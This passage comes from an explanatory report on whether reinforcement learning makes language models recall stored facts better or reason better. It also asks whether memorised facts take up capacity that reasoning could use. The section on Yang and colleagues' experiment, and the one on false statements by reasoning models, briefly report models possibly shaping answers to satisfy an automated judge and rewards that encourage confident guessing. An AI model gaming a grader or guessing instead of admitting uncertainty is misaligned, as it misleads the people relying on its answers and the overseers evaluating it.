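| SimpleQA | 5.4, 4.7 | 3.6, 4.3 | 4.2, 3.9 |

RL improves scores by about 27% on average in relative terms. Without SimpleQA, where RL made no real difference, the average relative gain is about 36%, and the absolute gain is 10 percentage points. On Natural Questions, RL brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model level with a Qwen model ten times its size without RL, which scored 34.6%. RL raised the larger model's score to 49.6%.

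Simpler methods did less well than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers taught the models the training questions but helped little with new ones. Taking the most common of 32 answers hardly helped either, because on these questions that answer was often wrong. Asking the untrained models to reason first helped more, but not consistently.

### Better access or new facts

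Yang and colleagues conclude that RL makes stored facts more accessible and does not add new ones. The training questions didn't cover the test facts, so the models can't have learned the test answers from the rewards. The gains were also largest for facts that were already fairly accessible. Before training, the team sampled 128 answers to each test question. They then looked at the Natural Questions items that a model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token. RL corrected about 52% of these errors where 9 to 16 of the samples had been right, but only 6% to 13% where none had been.

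The pass@k results also fit this explanation. After RL, the models did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before it, but their lead over the original models narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found similar sharpening in mathematics, except that here the trained models generally stayed ahead up to at least 64 attempts.

#### What the hardest questions contributed

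To find out which training questions helped most, Yang and colleagues grouped them by how many of the 128 answers had been right before RL, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Training only on questions with at least 65 right answers achieved 31% of the gain from the full training set. Questions with 3 to 64 right answers achieved 70%, and questions with none achieved 83%, although they made up about 18% of the full training set. These percentages come from separate runs, so they aren't shares of the original gain.

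A model can learn from a question it failed 128 times because training gives it more chances. Each question got 40 attempts during training, with five rollouts in each of eight passes through the data. If the chance of a right answer is 0.5%, the model has a 53% chance of failing all 128 initial attempts, but an 18% chance of succeeding at least once during training, even if its success rate never improves. GRPO also gives rare successes extra weight.

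This explains how the model can learn the answers to hard training questions, but not why it then does better on questions about other facts. Something more general about how it answers must have changed, but the experiments don't identify what.

The models may have partly learned to give answers in a form the judge would accept. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it. The judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, an improvement of 14 points, while the people accepted 56 and 64, an improvement of only 8. The judge never accepted an answer that people considered wrong, but it rejected some they considered right, 11 from before RL and 5 from after. With samples this small, some of the difference could be chance.

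#### A second test of access

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested access more directly. They searched large text collections to estimate how often the two halves of a fact, such as a person and an occupation, appeared together in pretraining text. They then trained models with RL only on facts whose halves seemed never to appear together and that the models got wrong. They tested the models on facts whose halves often appeared together but that the models had failed to give in three attempts.

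RL raised accuracy on these common but inaccessible facts from 0% to 10.1% in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 1.0% for SFT on the same training facts. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 7.1% with RL and 0.6% with SFT. The training and test facts involved different kinds of relations, so the models can't just have learned, say, which occupations are common. About nine in ten test facts remained inaccessible after RL.

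The two teams disagree about how much models learn from their wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly sampled new answers and used only the right ones for SFT. This reached 9.6%, statistically indistinguishable from GRPO. When Yang and colleagues tried a similar method on Natural Questions, Llama reached only 36.7%, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. In both studies, though, training on the model's own recent answers generally worked better than training on answers from elsewhere.

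### How reasoning helps a model remember

Models can also recall more if they reason before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Switching modes doesn't change a model's parameters, so the stored facts stay the same. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions in each mode.

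Turning reasoning on raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Reasoning therefore led the models to facts they had not produced in 100 direct answers. Breaking questions into steps is unlikely to explain the gain, because about 90% of the SimpleQA questions asked for a single fact and there was no sign that reasoning helped more with the complex ones.

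#### Extra computation

Reasoning may help recall because writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Pass@1 rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching to reasoning mode.

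On SimpleQA, performance improved as filler text increased to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. No amount of filler fully matched the model's real reasoning.

#### Related facts

The content of the reasoning also helps recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

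To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest as context. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length, even when reasoning was off. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with medical codes. When asked directly what a code meant, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right description 54% of the time, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 78% of the time. When prompted to work through the classification before answering, DeepSeek-V3 scored 72% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79%. DeepSeek-V3 evidently had much of the knowledge but did not usually work through the classification to retrieve it unless prompted.

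Neither comparison isolates the effect of RL. Turning reasoning on changes how a model answers without changing its training, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ in more than one kind of training. But if reasoning RL teaches a model to write useful chains of thought, it could improve recall without adding any facts.

### How familiar facts help reasoning

Knowledge may also affect how well models reason, even when they have all the information they need. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia excerpts. They then made ten invented versions of each excerpt, replacing names, numbers and dates without otherwise changing the sentences or the logic. In one version, the question is how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, an invented place, in 1938 and the creation of a council in 1949. A person could work this out from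 the excerpt as easily as a similar question about France.

All nine models did worse on the invented documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest fall in any category was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo 3 model on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or working with dates.

However, models also got worse at questions that only required finding a stated fact in the document. Scores fell by an average of about 5.5 points on these questions and 7.2 on reasoning questions, so most of the loss on reasoning questions may come from reading unfamiliar material. For example, invented names could be harder to keep track of.

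The models also rarely gave the memorised answer. When they got a reasoning question about an invented document wrong, their answer matched the one for the real document only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. For one model, Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether accuracy fell further when the original names were more common in its training text, and found no clear relationship.

These results show that models are more reliable on familiar material, but most of their ability doesn't depend on it. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real documents and 92.3% on the invented ones. Most of the benefit of reasoning training also carried over to the invented documents. The version of OLMo 3 trained to think at length beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real documents and by 12.6 points on those about invented ones. RL was only one of the differences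 in their training.

### Whether answers come from reasoning or memory

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, its answer might come from memory. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) tested this by interfering with reasoning and memory separately on multiple-choice questions that a model already answered correctly.

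To interfere with reasoning, one study added a misleading remark to the end of the model's chain of thought, such as a claim that an expert preferred option B. To interfere with memory, it used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make the model associate the question with a wrong answer. Both methods changed some answers in every model tested. When the remark and the planted memory pointed to different wrong answers, the model sometimes followed one and sometimes the other.

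Models were harder to mislead on mathematics and logic, and larger models resisted both kinds of interference better. Distilled models were more likely than RL models to give the planted answer, and they often wrote reasoning to justify it after retrieving it from memory. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues count the smaller Qwen3 models as RL models, but Qwen's developers trained many of them largely by distillation from bigger ones.

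Wang and colleagues made a better comparison by testing one model before and after RL. They used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 1,350 mathematics and logic questions. When they used both kinds of interference at once, the share of answers that followed the planted memory fell from 38% to 26%, and the share that followed the misleading remark fell by the same amount. Accuracy in other subjects rose from 71.6% to 74.5%. RL seems to have made the model rely more on its own reasoning, though memory still had a large influence.

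Wang and colleagues point out that in this kind of training, a model that remembers the answer to a practice problem gets the full reward even if its reasoning is poor. They therefore added a step that made the model forget the answers to the practice problems during RL. This reduced the influence of planted memories to 23% and raised accuracy in other subjects to 75.7%. The extra gain in accuracy is small, but it suggests that recall can interfere with learning to reason.

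Tang, Wang and Zhang, in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, offer some evidence that facts and reasoning are more separable. They found that the parameter changes from SFT, which developers often use to teach new facts, were nearly orthogonal to those from RL, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. But two random directions in a space of billions of parameters are also nearly orthogonal, so this doesn't show that facts and reasoning occupy different parts of a model.

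### False statements by reasoning models

A model that recalls more facts isn't necessarily more truthful, because it may also attempt more questions that it can't answer. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older reasoning model o1 answered 47% correctly and made false statements on 16%. The figures were 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for the smaller o4-mini.

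OpenAI explained that o3 made more true claims and more false ones because it made more claims overall. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%, and for every 100 questions o3 gave about 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1.

Some later reasoning models had this problem to a lesser degree. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's responses with reasoning were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than o3's. But the comparison allowed web search, so it is weak evidence about recall from memory.

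One likely cause of false answers is a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, which encourages guessing. If a developer instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $2p-1$ on average. Guessing then scores better than declining only when $p$ is above one half. Yang and colleagues used the 1-or-0 reward, so the models' higher accuracy doesn't show that they became better at recognising what they didn't know. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers who have used RL specifically to reduce false statements.

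The 2026 results from Gekhman and colleagues suggest that reasoning can help or harm, depending on whether the facts the model recalls along the way are true. They used a model with web search to check the facts Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled in its reasoning. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

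Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and still found that attempts containing false facts were correct somewhat less often. Some of these comparisons used as few as ten attempts of each kind, and noise in such small samples can make the fitted relationship look like a gap. Even so, keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would have raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%, although this required checking the facts against the web.

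## Whether parameters that hold memorised facts could serve reasoning instead

Memorised facts take up capacity in a model even when a task doesn't require them. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date that takes 16 bits to specify uses the capacity of about eight parameters. An ordinary model computes with those parameters even when it answers a question about a seating plan, and it could have got the date from a search engine instead of storing it. Several people have therefore proposed building models that store fewer facts and use the freed capacity for reasoning.

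### The cognitive core

If much of a model's capacity holds facts that it could look up, a model of the same size without those facts might reason better, or a smaller model might reason equally well. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised this idea in 2025 as the "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability.

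An essay on an online forum had predicted such models a few weeks earlier. Its author argued that every sentence of pretraining text makes a model memorise more but improves its thinking only a little. Long chains of thought increase the compute spent on what the model has memorised, because it uses its parameters again for every token. The author also expected such models to be safer, because people could see what a model was thinking about by reading what it looked up.

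The idea also appeals to people who want capable models on ordinary devices. Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, points out that a model doesn't need to store the plot of an anime series to find the most important email in an inbox. A model without such details might be small enough to run on a phone all day.

Karpathy also thinks that memory can hinder a model. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* quotes an interview in which he said that AI agents are poor at anything unlike what exists on the internet, and might be better if they knew less. In the same interview, he described a program for which he had written his own routine to synchronise eight chips. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard tool, which he had deliberately left out.

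Reusing parameters that hold memorised facts would improve reasoning only if facts and reasoning compete for the same capacity and reasoning is short of it. Jelassi and colleagues give some reason to doubt the second condition, since reasoning levelled off when they added storage without computation. If reasoning is mainly limited by computation, removing facts won't help it much.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning won't remove memorised facts by itself, because it changes the parameters so little that most of those facts stay in place. Developers would have to remove the facts afterwards or prevent the model from memorising them.

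### Cutting memorised text out of a trained model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried to separate the parts of a model used for many inputs from the parts used for only a few (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

Their method depends on how a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, responds to small changes in its parameters. Near the end of training, a small change $\delta$ to the parameters $\theta$ affects the loss $L$ roughly as follows:

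$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

$H$ describes the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in each direction. On a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a slight change makes the model lose the exact wording. But other passages depend on other directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one passage in 10,000 and zero on the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 on every passage. Averaged over all the text, the first has a curvature of 0.01 and the second 1. The loss is therefore almost flat on average in directions that store individual passages, and more curved in directions that many passages share.

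$H$ is far too large to compute for a language model, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it separately for each weight matrix $W$. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model, recorded the matrix's inputs and how strongly the loss responded to its outputs, and used these records to split the matrix into parts:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature of part }(i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

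Each part links an input pattern $v_j$ to an output pattern $u_i$ with strength $C_{ij}$. $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in the text, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output pattern. Merullo and colleagues kept enough of the highest-curvature parts to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They edited two matrices in each of three layers of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

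| Kind of task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied source | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

This is fairly good evidence that logical reasoning doesn't depend on the same parts of a model as recitation. But arithmetic shares some parts with recitation. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

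Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised individual sums or whether precise calculation needs parts of the model that it uses for little else. Goodfire compares the model's way of doing arithmetic to people's reliance on multiplication tables. Losing precise calculation might not matter much for a cognitive core, because the model could use a calculator.

The edit's effect on facts also depends on how common they are. Accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The edit therefore separates what many texts use from what few texts use, which isn't quite the same as separating reasoning from facts. It might, for example, remove a method of proof that appears in only a few textbooks.

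The edited model also got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the effective number of equally likely options for each next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Curvature may not be essential to the result, because a simpler edit that dropped the weakest parts of the matrices without measuring curvature suppressed recitation about as well.

The experiment also does not show that removing memories improves reasoning, although some logic scores rose by a few percent. Merullo and colleagues give an example, "False or not (True) and False", that the edited model gets right and the original gets wrong. But the edited model still wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true. It reaches the right answer only because it then joins this result to "False" with "and", and anything joined to "False" in this way is false.

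The clearest improvement came in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of these wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A model trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%. Forgetting false labels should help a classifier, so this result doesn't show that a language model would benefit from forgetting correct facts such as birth dates.

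More importantly, the edit only empties parts of the model without reusing them. Goodfire suggests training some of the lost abilities back in. Training the emptied parts on reasoning instead would test more directly whether the freed capacity is useful.

### Training on fewer facts

Karpathy's approach is to change the training data. In 2024 he argued that ordinary text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts, so a model can't learn one without the other. He said models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because large models would first have to rewrite the text into better training material. He expected that a model the size of GPT-2, trained on a perfect set of this material, would be very capable by 2024 standards, though it might forget some chemistry.

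Small models have improved. Goedecke notes that GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, while a more recent model from Google's Gemma family, about 58 times smaller, scores about 65%. One reason he gives is distillation, in which a small model learns from the probabilities that a large one assigns to every possible next token. These carry much more information than the single token that came next in the text. But MMLU is partly a test of knowledge, so this improvement doesn't show that small models have given up facts to reason better. They may just be making better use of their capacity for both.

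The models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained on arithmetic stories came closer to learning without facts, but they couldn't apply their skill to a new kind of story that pretraining had hardly covered. A reasoning model that has to work in law, medicine and engineering may therefore need at least some text from each field.

A developer could also keep the text but stop the model from memorising its facts. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) put facts in an outside database and add lookups to the training text. When a sentence gives someone's date of birth, for example, the model learns to look up the date. Training does not penalise the model for failing to predict the date itself, and so does not push it to memorise the date.

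Zhao and colleagues report that these models are competitive with significantly larger ones on standard benchmarks, and that people can inspect and correct the database. The benchmark result fits the idea that a smaller model could do the same work, although the lookups may explain much of the performance. The stronger claim, that parameters freed from storing facts improve reasoning, would require the models to do better on problems where the database doesn't help.

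### Moving facts into a separate memory

Other researchers keep facts in parameters but reserve some of the parameters for them. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a method that fetches a small part of a large memory bank for each document, based on its topic. The paper reports that training a 160-million-parameter model with a 4.6-billion-parameter bank takes less than 1.7 times as much compute as training the small model alone. A phone could keep the small model in fast memory and the bank in slower storage. The paper covers mainly rare facts, and improving the small model's reasoning is left for future work.

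Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, train the memory as a second language model. For each point in a text, they search a collection of 207 billion tokens for the most similar passages and note which tokens came next. The memory learns to predict the results of this search, so it doesn't need the collection afterwards. The two models then read the same text side by side, and the system mixes their predictions for each next token $y$:

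$$p_{\text{final}}(y)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{base}}(y)+\alpha\,p_{\text{memory}}(y)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the memory gets. A base model with 410 million parameters averaged 29.9 on 17 tests. Adding a memory with 6.9 billion parameters raised its average to 37.3, slightly higher than a single model with 12 billion parameters.

The small base model may have contributed very little to beating a larger model, because the memory attached to it began as an ordinary language model with 6.9 billion parameters that scored 36.3 on its own. An experiment with memories for biology and law also shows that attaching a second model helps even when that model is an ordinary one. On a law test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 26.9 alone, 29.1 with an ordinary model trained on legal text, and 30.8 with a memory trained on the same text.

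The largest gains were on factual questions. Adding a memory of equal size to a model with 2.8 billion parameters raised its score on TriviaQA from 8.3% to 17.1%. Its score on LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logic, rose only from 21.7% to 22.0%, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the 17 tests was a mathematics test. The base models also stayed fixed, so they couldn't have used any spare capacity to reason better.

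#### The closest comparison so far

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at DeepSeek, add a memory called Engram to a model and train the two together. Engram is a large table from which the model retrieves entries according to the last two or three tokens. The model then compares each entry with the rest of the text and reduces the entry's influence if it doesn't fit, since "Wales" means something different in "Prince of Wales" and "north Wales".

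The team compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. One had 72 selectable experts in each layer. The other had 55, and the 5.7 billion parameters this freed went into the table. A third model also had 55, with a table of 18.5 billion parameters. The scores below are in percent.

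| Test | Experts only | Fewer experts and a table | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

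At equal size and compute, moving parameters into the table improved both recall and reasoning. Reasoning improved at least as much as recall on most of these tests, which is surprising if the table mainly stores facts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues think the table replaces some of the processing that the model's layers would otherwise do, which frees those layers for other work. An ordinary model can take six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its separate words, and a table entry could supply much of the result at once. In their model, the representation of a name at the fifth layer most resembled the one at about the twelfth layer of the model without a table.

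On this explanation, the model gains computation, and the amount of factual storage matters much less. The results with the larger table fit this fairly well. Both factual scores rose, but the competition mathematics score did not change and the programming score was lower than with the smaller table.

Another limit is that a table can usefully replace only some of a model's experts. In smaller experiments, the team varied what share of the parameters that a model doesn't use for a given token went to the table instead of to experts. Prediction was best with about 20–25% in the table. At about 60%, the model did roughly as well as one without a table, and beyond that it did worse.

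These results come from one model of each design, and DeepSeek was testing its own invention. Neither model had been through reasoning RL when it was tested. The experiment shows that dividing a model's capacity differently can help reasoning. But both models learned from the same text, so the model with the table had no fewer facts to learn, and its experts could still store as many as before.

### Running the same layers several times

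If a lack of computation limits reasoning, developers could add computation without removing any facts. A looped model does this by passing its output back through the same layers before it predicts a token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of such models, called Ouro, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The smaller one has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and normally runs them four times. It can also learn to stop early on easy tokens.

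Looping, which runs a model's layers more than once, did not increase the number of facts models could store in a repeat of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment on memorising invented biographies. Models of 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops.

It did help them work with what they had stored. In another test, small models had to evaluate nested sums and products on numbers that wrap around after 22, without writing any intermediate steps. The table shows the percentage of answers they got right.

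| Model | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 operations | Up to 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 12 separate layers, run once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The last two models use the same amount of computation, although the looped one has a sixth as many layers. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn questions that combine three invented facts, such as who teaches the instructor of someone's mentor. Zhu, Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified looped model, the number of passes needed to check whether a chain of facts connects two people grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Each pass can join short chains into ones twice as long, so going from 8 links to 16 takes about one more pass.

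#### Small reasoning models compared

Full-sized Ouro models show a similar split between knowledge and mathematics. The next table compares their scores, again in percent, with those of Qwen3 models after both were trained to reason at length.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 65.0 | 46.3 | 45.5 |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 64.7 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
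| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 32.0 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 61.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 73.0 | 66.7 | 59.1 |

The smaller Ouro model roughly matched the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in mathematics but scored nine points lower on GPQA, which needs more knowledge of science. In the versions without the final training, Ouro also scored lower than Qwen3 on MMLU (67% against 73%), but it scored higher on MATH-500 (82% against 60%).

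These comparisons don't isolate the effect of looping, because the two families were trained on different data. The later stages of Ouro's training included a lot of mathematics, and its final supervised fine-tuning used 3.5 million mathematics examples. Looping also saves only memory, not computation. Running 24 layers four times takes about as much computation as running 96 separate layers once, so the smaller Ouro needs roughly as much per token as an ordinary model four times its size.

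Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and DAPO, to improve Ouro's reasoning after supervised fine-tuning, but neither produced a significant gain. They attribute this to software that couldn't handle a varying number of passes, and suspect that such small models had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning. Ouro's results therefore came from its design and its training on text and worked examples.

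Looping both strengthens and weakens the case for a cognitive core. It shows that a model with little room for facts can do difficult mathematics. But Ouro achieved this by doing more computation with the same parameters, which suggests that memorised facts weren't what had limited small models.

### Whether reasoning depends on the facts

Goedecke doubts that the most useful models will ever be strong reasoners with almost no general knowledge. People learn methods of reasoning from particular cases and can apply them more widely only after a lot of practice. A model may likewise depend on its memory of many cases, and could lose its methods of reasoning if those memories were removed.

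He also points to work by Anthropic that found broader concepts in larger models. A question about dogs might activate only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, but also patterns for "animal" and "pet" in a large one. If good reasoning requires such concepts and they take many parameters, a small core won't have them, however few facts it stores.

Looking things up also takes some knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of a disease won't think to search for it, even if the patient's symptoms match it. A useful reasoning core would need at least an outline of each subject, and nobody knows how many parameters that would take.

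The evidence so far suggests that familiar facts help reasoning, but it doesn't suggest that reasoning depends heavily on them. In *MemoReason*, models lost only a few points when invented names and dates replaced familiar ones. In the Goodfire study, an edit that removed most recitation barely lowered logic scores. However, both studies tested models that had learned from an enormous number of facts, so they don't show whether the models could have learned to reason without those facts.

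#### Memories that use the machinery of reasoning

Evidence also suggests that models don't keep memories and reasoning in separate places. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. A model had to memorise these wrong answers to reproduce them.

The models first learned to add. After about 4,000 training steps, they gave the true sum even for problems labelled with wrong answers, and only later began to memorise those answers. By the end, they could both add and recall the memorised answers. When the researchers read off a model's provisional answer partway through its layers, its first digit was correct for about half of the mislabelled problems. The memorised digit replaced it only at the last layer.

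In a second task, models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which normally require working out who Adam's mentor is first. Some training answers were wrong, and a model could have memorised those without identifying the mentor. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also became much worse at giving the memorised wrong answers.

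They warn that attempts to reduce memorisation could therefore damage reasoning. But they mainly found that memorised answers relied on the steps of reasoning, rather than the reverse. The parts needed for reasoning seemed to be a subset of those needed for memorisation. If so, a careful edit might remove the other parts and leave reasoning intact, which would fit the Goodfire results for logic. The memorised answers in these experiments also contradicted a rule that the model knew, so a model may store facts that contradict no rule, such as birth dates, differently.

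### Reinforcement learning from the start

If models learn facts and reasoning together because they learn both from text, a developer could try teaching reasoning first. In *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose doing this by starting with RL. They argue that a model can often predict text by learning which words tend to occur together, without learning the reasoning that produced the text. Later RL then starts with a model that relies on these associations, and may never change that.

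Starting with RL on ordinary language is impractical because an untrained model produces random tokens. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, it would guess a particular three-token answer about once in 64 trillion attempts, compared with once in a thousand for a vocabulary of ten. Han and colleagues therefore suggest starting with artificial tasks that use very few tokens and gradually making them more like language. The reasoning model would see only a short stretch of text at a time, to limit the chance patterns it could exploit. It would also learn to read from and write to a large external memory.

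The evidence offered for the diagnosis is a test in which models from 2024 had to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and examples in the prompt. The models averaged 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, the only one with extensive reasoning RL, did best overall, but in the harder language it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. The models struggled to apply familiar methods in an unfamiliar notation, but the test doesn't show that knowledge caused the problem, and o1's lead suggests that RL after ordinary pretraining can reduce it.

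Han and colleagues also trained programs to play Go on a small board. A program that learned only by RL won every game against one that had imitated strong human players. It won 66% of games against a program that had first imitated humans and then learned by RL with a penalty for drifting from its earlier play. When that penalty was five times larger, the RL-only program won 92%.

The penalty seems to have mattered more than the imitation. Han and colleagues accept that both kinds of program could end up playing equally well with unlimited training and no penalty. They argue that language models need the penalty because without it the models would learn to earn rewards with gibberish. That is less of a danger when software checks the answers, and several of the reasoning RL runs in earlier sections used a tiny penalty or none. Success at Go also doesn't show that a model could learn language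 and general reasoning this way. Go has a small set of moves and a clear winner, and the proposed curriculum for language is still an outline.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies directly tests whether a model reasons better because it has fewer facts to store. DeepSeek matched the size and compute of its two models but gave both all the facts. Zhao and colleagues have a way of keeping facts out of a model's parameters. A direct test would use this method on one of two models matched in size and compute, then compare how well they reason.

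Testing this would require models with the same design, number of parameters and training compute. One would train on ordinary text. Another would train on the same text, but with no penalty for failing to predict facts that a database could supply. Since this gives the second model fewer tokens to learn from, a third would train with no penalty on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. Questions about obscure facts would confirm that the second model had stored fewer of them.

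All three would then get the same reasoning RL and the same token budget. The researchers would switch the database off and test them on new problems that state every fact needed to solve them, measuring pass@1 and coverage.

If the model with fewer facts did better than the one with random gaps, and its lead were largest at small sizes, where parameters are scarcest, that would strongly support the idea of a cognitive core. Equal scores would suggest that facts weren't taking up parameters needed for reasoning. If the model with fewer facts did worse, learning facts would seem to be part of how models learn to reason.

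## Whether measures of general capability have risen with reinforcement learning

The leading companies don't publish controlled comparisons of their largest models, so outsiders have to rely on test scores. If RL has made these models more capable in general, a measure that combines many tests should have risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. It has, but several other things also changed at about that time.

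### How one number can stand for many tests

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (These figures come from Epoch AI's summary. Its methods paragraph has them the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

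Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, released six years apart, and GPT-2 would score lower on almost any test. Model rankings may differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the agreement between benchmarks to place all models on one scale. It assumes that a model's expected score depends on the model's capability $C$ and on the benchmark's difficulty $D$ and slope $a$:

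$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one with 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 should score 88%. The fit uses every available score, so it can compare two models with no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and only the differences between models' points are meaningful.

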